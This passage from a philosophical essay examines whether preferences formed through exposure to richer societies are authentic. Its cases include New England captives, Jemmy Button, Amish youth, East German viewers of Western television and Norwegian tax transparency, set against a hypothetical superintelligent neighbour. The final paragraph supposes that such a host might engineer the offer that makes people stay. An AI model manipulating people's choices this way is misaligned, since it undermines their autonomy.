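Franklin's evidence was anecdotal. More than two centuries later, the historians Alden Vaughan and Daniel Richter went through the records of New England captives and found that only a small share had stayed with their Native American captors. People captured as children were the most likely to stay. A girl captured at seven and ransomed at fifteen would have spent half her life with her adoptive parents. If she ran back to them, she may have been choosing her family more than a way of life. Her captors had also taken her by violence, often killing the relatives she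 might otherwise have wanted to go home to. Even if her love for her new family was entirely her own, it would be strange for her captors to cite it in their defence.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau used a similar story in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A Dutch governor at the Cape of Good Hope had raised a Khoikhoi boy as a European, dressing him in fine clothes and having him taught several languages. As a young man, the Khoikhoi visited his relatives, then returned to the fort in a sheepskin and handed back his clothes. He said that he would live and die by the customs of his ancestors, asked to keep only his necklace and cutlass, and ran off. Rousseau asked why, if European life was so much better, people who had seen it kept refusing it. He expected the reply that they didn't know enough to judge. He answered that happiness is a matter of feeling more than of reason, so they could judge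 it as well as any philosopher.

That answer is somewhat convincing, but Rousseau took the story from a travel book and chose it because it suited his argument. A young man who grew up at the fort, liked it and stayed there as a clerk would have made a less interesting story.

Jemmy Button was a Yaghan boy from Tierra del Fuego. Robert FitzRoy, captain of the *Beagle*, took him and three others to England in 1830, where one of the four soon died of smallpox. Charles Darwin, who sailed with the survivors when FitzRoy took them home, described Jemmy as fond of gloves and upset if anyone dirtied his polished shoes. When the ship left Jemmy with his family in early 1833, Darwin had little doubt that he would have liked to leave with the crew. When the *Beagle* returned a year later, Jemmy was thin and long-haired and wore only a scrap of blanket. He still used his knife and fork properly at FitzRoy's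 table, but he had married and had no wish to return to England.

His preferences seem to have followed his surroundings, like those of Nussbaum's people who prefer the city when in the city and the country when in the country. On Elster's view, that would suggest that his preferences adapted to England and then again to home. But Jemmy also had a wife by 1834, and as with Harman's young mother, loving a particular person can give someone a new and good reason to prefer the life he has. Darwin thought Jemmy's wife was the explanation. Our only accounts of what Jemmy felt come from the Englishmen, and he was speaking to the captain who had taken him away.

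Colonial contact then made it impossible for many peoples to keep their old way of life. Missionaries settled among the Yaghan in the following decades, and epidemics killed most of them. A survivor who moved to the mission and said he preferred it wasn't comparing it with the life his grandparents had led, because that life no longer existed. His preference might have been sincere and sensible, but it doesn't show whether he would have chosen the mission if disease hadn't come with it.

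### Young people who join the Amish church

The Amish are a Christian people, mostly in the United States, who limit their use of modern technology and baptise people only when they are old enough to choose. From about sixteen until baptism, young people have more freedom, and some use it to try cars, smartphones and alcohol. The sociologist Donald Kraybill and his colleagues estimate that about 85% eventually join the church. Since the Amish live amid a much richer society, one might conclude that about 85% of those who see the alternative turn it down.

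The 85% who join the church may not all prefer Amish life to life outside. Amish children usually leave school at about fourteen, which the US Supreme Court allowed in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), so a young person who leaves the community has few qualifications. She may also have to find new friends, a place to live and perhaps a new religion. Suppose she scores Amish life at 6 and life outside at 7, but the difficulty of the first years after leaving would lower the second score to 5. She joins the church and is counted in the 85%, along with people who would stay even if leaving were easy.

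A weekend of driving around with other Amish teenagers doesn't teach anyone what it is like to live as an outsider either. It is closer to Mara's month, except that Mara's hosts were trying to make a good impression. Church members may shun someone who leaves after baptism, but people who never join don't face formal shunning. This gives a doubtful young person a reason to decide early, when she has seen the least.

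Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part in *Yoder*, objected that the court had mostly considered what the parents wanted. Only one of the children had testified about her own wishes. Douglas thought a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that her parents could close off those lives by ending her schooling early, before she had considered them. He had a point, but more schooling would also have shaped what the child wanted. The retention figure would be more informative if we knew how it changed when leaving became easier, for example in places where former members help people who have just left find work and housing.

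### Watching the West without going there

For most people in the human domain, exposure would mean seeing a richer society without moving there. East Germany provides an unusually good test of what this kind of exposure does. From the 1950s until reunification in 1990, most East Germans could pick up West German television, but distance and hills kept the signal out of areas where about a tenth of the population lived, including the region around Dresden, which East Germans called the "valley of the clueless". In one survey of young people, 68% of those in the Dresden district never watched Western television, compared with under 2% in the nearby district of Cottbus. People could rarely move house, and the areas with and without a signal were otherwise much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to television.

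Hyll and Schneider (2013), in *Der Einfluss des Fernsehkonsums auf unsere Präferenzen*, used a survey of 3,564 mostly young East Germans from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. Respondents said how important it was to them to acquire property such as a house or an expensive car. Hyll and Schneider estimate that watching Western television every day instead of never raised the chance of having high consumer ambitions from 9% to 14%. In surveys from the early 1970s, when fewer people watched Western television, ambitions about income didn't differ between regions.

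Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, analysed the same survey and found, unexpectedly, that Western television made young East Germans *more* supportive of their communist government, by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers doesn't show this effect, probably because people who disliked the government were keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used where people lived to estimate the effect, since people hadn't chosen their homes for the television reception.

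Applying to emigrate from East Germany was risky, since applicants could lose their jobs or face prosecution. People in parts of the Dresden district without West German television applied at more than twice the rate of people in parts that received it. In the town of Weissenberg, residents put up an illegal satellite dish. Local officials who wanted to keep it reported that people were much more content and that everyone who had applied to leave had withdrawn their application.

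Bursztyn and Cantoni's *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* gives figures for what happened after the border opened. The table lists those figures beside the earlier results.

| | Without Western television | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Young people with high consumer ambitions, 1988–89 | 9% | 14% |
| Yearly applications to emigrate per 1,000 residents, Dresden district, 1985–88 | 6.03 | 2.82 |
| Residents moving to West Germany, 1991 | 0.34% | 0.37% |
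| Residents moving to West Germany, 1993 | 0.61% | 0.60% |

People who had watched the richer society for decades were less likely than others to apply to leave while leaving was dangerous, and about as likely to move once it was easy. There are no local figures for 1989 and 1990, when most of the migration happened, and they could have been more or less likely than others to move in those years. But the later figures do not support the idea that seeing a richer way of life every evening creates a lasting urge to join it.

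Kern and Hainmueller think escapism best explains their result. East German towns had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and people watched Western television mainly for entertainment. Those who could receive it were a good deal more satisfied with their leisure, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They also felt slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps because they had seen reports of its crime and unemployment, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

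If this is right, the lower number of applications doesn't require any change in what people cared about. An evening at home was better with a Western film than without one. Television raised the score for staying in Mara's table by improving the life of those who stayed. A screen at the border could do the same, and the neighbour's most popular programmes might keep people from leaving.

The effect on political opinions is harder to defend as learning. Western television made young people agree more with the survey statement "I am convinced of the Leninist/Marxist worldview", although West German entertainment, such as quiz shows, gave them no reason to think Marxism was true. To pass Colburn's test, a viewer would have to be able to go on believing in Marxism-Leninism after acknowledging that they believed it partly because they enjoyed what was on television, which would be difficult.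 Stronger agreement with "I feel closely attached to East Germany" is easier to accept, because people have some reason to like a place that is more pleasant to live in. Exposure to a richer society could therefore distort people's judgement in favour of their own society as well as against it.

The survey covered only teenagers and young adults, and the government they were asked about collapsed within a year. In *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern found no evidence that Western television played an important part in mobilising the protests of 1989, although many people have credited it with helping to bring the government down.

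### What the advertisements did

Bursztyn and Cantoni compared what about 9,300 East German households bought in 1993, after Western goods had reached their shops. Households in areas that had received Western television before 1990 didn't spend more in total than the others, and they were no less likely to save and no more likely to borrow. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a rise in total spending of more than about 2%.

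Households in the areas with a signal did spend their money differently. They spent about 1.5% more on a type of product than households without one for each extra minute a day that West German television had advertised it in the 1980s. Soap, toothpaste and similar products had almost three minutes of advertising a day, so these households spent over 4% more on them. By 1998 the difference had disappeared.

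Advertising here seems to have redirected people's wants without adding to the total, which fits poorly with Galbraith's view that it keeps increasing how much people want. Bursztyn and Cantoni admit that an effect on total spending might have faded before 1993, or that households might have wanted to spend more but been unable to. The results also fit slightly poorly with Hyll and Schneider's, since we might expect people with greater ambitions for houses and cars to borrow for them. Perhaps people's ambitions in 1989 were mostly daydreams, which changed once people could see the prices.

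The advertisers weren't trying to influence East Germans, who couldn't buy the products. But an advertisement can change someone's taste in toothpaste without being aimed at them, just as the neighbour's lights across the river can change what people want. Intent can still matter to whether someone has been interfered with.

The effect had disappeared by 1998, but nobody had taken the new options away, so this doesn't show whether the preference would pass Elster's test of whether it lasts. After 1990 the whole country had the same channels and shops. The people around Dresden may have caught up with everyone else, or the others may have lost interest in what they had seen advertised. Either change would leave no difference between the regions.

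### Albania and Brazil

Many Albanians secretly watched Italian television under communism. When the regime fell apart in 1991, tens of thousands of them crossed the Adriatic, and in August one ship, the *Vlora*, carried about 20,000 people to Bari. Italy sent most of the passengers back. The sociologist Nicola Mai, who interviewed young Albanians, argued that Italian television had helped them imagine different lives.

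Albania was also desperately poor, running out of food and close to chaos, and its border had only just opened. People had reason to leave whether or not they had watched television. Television may have persuaded them to choose Italy, but what they had seen of it was largely game shows and advertisements, which showed very little of how a new arrival without money or papers would live. Their wish to leave could then be fully their own, while their wish to go to Italy in particular rested on a false picture. A border agency that wanted to respect both wishes would let people go and tell them more about Italy.

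Soap operas seem to have lowered fertility in Brazil, according to a 2012 study by La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea that Bursztyn and Cantoni set beside their own results. The Globo network reached different parts of the country at different times, and women had fewer children in the areas it had reached. The effect was strongest among poorer women. Globo's serials were mostly about small, glamorous city families. La Ferrara and her colleagues found that 72% of the leading female characters aged fifty or under had no children and another 21% had only one.

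No character had to recommend small families for this to happen. The birth figures fit two explanations. A woman whose mother, aunts and neighbours all had six children might have learned from a soap opera that a woman with one child could be happy and respected. That would be a new belief, though fiction is an odd place to get it, since writers decide how happy their characters are. Or she might have come to want the life of the women on the screen, as people want the clothes of someone they admire.

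Asking her years later wouldn't settle whether the new preference was her own. If she had stopped at two children, she would probably be glad, and if she had had a third, she would love the child and be glad of that, so Harman's point about the young mother applies either way. It would be better to ask whether she was free to act on what she wanted before the soap operas arrived. If her husband or priest had decided how many children she would have until then, the soap operas might have given her the idea that the decision was hers, and her new preference would have a better claim to be her own than the old one.

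### Seeing what other people have

When people can see a richer society but can't join it, or don't want to, the most likely harm is that what they have starts to seem inadequate. Hyll and Schneider describe a common view among economists who study happiness, that satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they aspire to. On this view, people should become less satisfied if television raises their aspirations and their incomes stay the same.

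The evidence from television is mixed. Bruni and Stanca (2006), in *Income Aspirations, Television and Happiness*, found that extra income adds less to the life satisfaction of heavy viewers than to that of occasional viewers, but heavy viewers differ from other people in many ways. *A Note on Income Aspirations, Television and Happiness* accepts their theory but questions their evidence. Chadi and Hoffmann (2023), in *Television, Health, and Happiness*, made a better comparison, because only some areas of West Germany could receive commercial channels over the air. People in those areas watched more television and were, if anything, more satisfied with their lives. People also enjoy watching the rich on television, and this enjoyment may outweigh their envy.

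Norway provides a cleaner test of the effects of comparison because entertainment wasn't involved. Its tax records had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, and Norwegians could look up what their neighbours and colleagues earned. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that, after the change, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. A one-point gap in happiness, for example, would have grown to about 1.3 points.

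A recession began at about the same time, so Perez-Truglia compared Norway with Germany, where tax records stayed private. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the change hardly affected Norwegians who had trouble getting online. Poorer people became more despondent, and richer people became a little prouder.

The disclosure in Norway had winners as well as losers, but nearly everyone in the human domain would be in the position of the poorer Norwegians if they compared themselves with the neighbour's citizens. However, people tend to compare themselves with those they consider their equals. Norwegians look up their relatives before they look up shipping magnates, and the Tristan islanders complained about what other workers earned, not about the Queen's wealth. The people of Mara's town might feel little envy of a superintelligence, but they would probably mind much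 more about a cousin who had joined last year and now looked thirty again.

A poorer Norwegian who looked up his colleagues' incomes might have become unhappy while wanting money exactly as much as before. He had learned a true fact and nobody had tampered with his wants, so he would have little ground for saying that his unhappiness wasn't really his. If Tomas the baker felt poor for the first time after seeing how his cousin lived, and joined the neighbour to stop feeling that way, his decision would be authentic on most accounts. It could still leave him worse off than if he had never looked, which was Velleman's worry about being given a choice.

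A society can discourage comparison without hiding the facts. In 2014 Norway started letting people see who had looked up their tax records, and searches fell sharply, though anyone with a serious reason could still look. The human domain could likewise keep the border open to anyone who asks, without broadcasting life on the other side into every home.

### How much wider the gap would be

In all these cases, the people in the richer society were human. They lived perhaps a few decades longer at most than people in the poorer one and wanted many of the same things. Tristan islanders could hold down jobs near Southampton within months of arriving, but they missed taking pride in feeding and clothing themselves. There may be no work for Mara among superintelligences. For that reason, we might expect more people to come home from the neighbour than from England.

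But England also did little to make the islanders want to stay. The government housed them in an old air force camp, newspapers mocked them, and ministers thought only some of them wanted to leave when nearly all did. A superintelligent host would have noticed these problems quickly. It could have built them a village by the sea with equal pay and potato fields, kept them healthy until they were 200, and brought their dogs. If 148 of them had then voted to stay, it would be hard to know whether they had changed their minds about England or the host had worked out what offer would make them stay.
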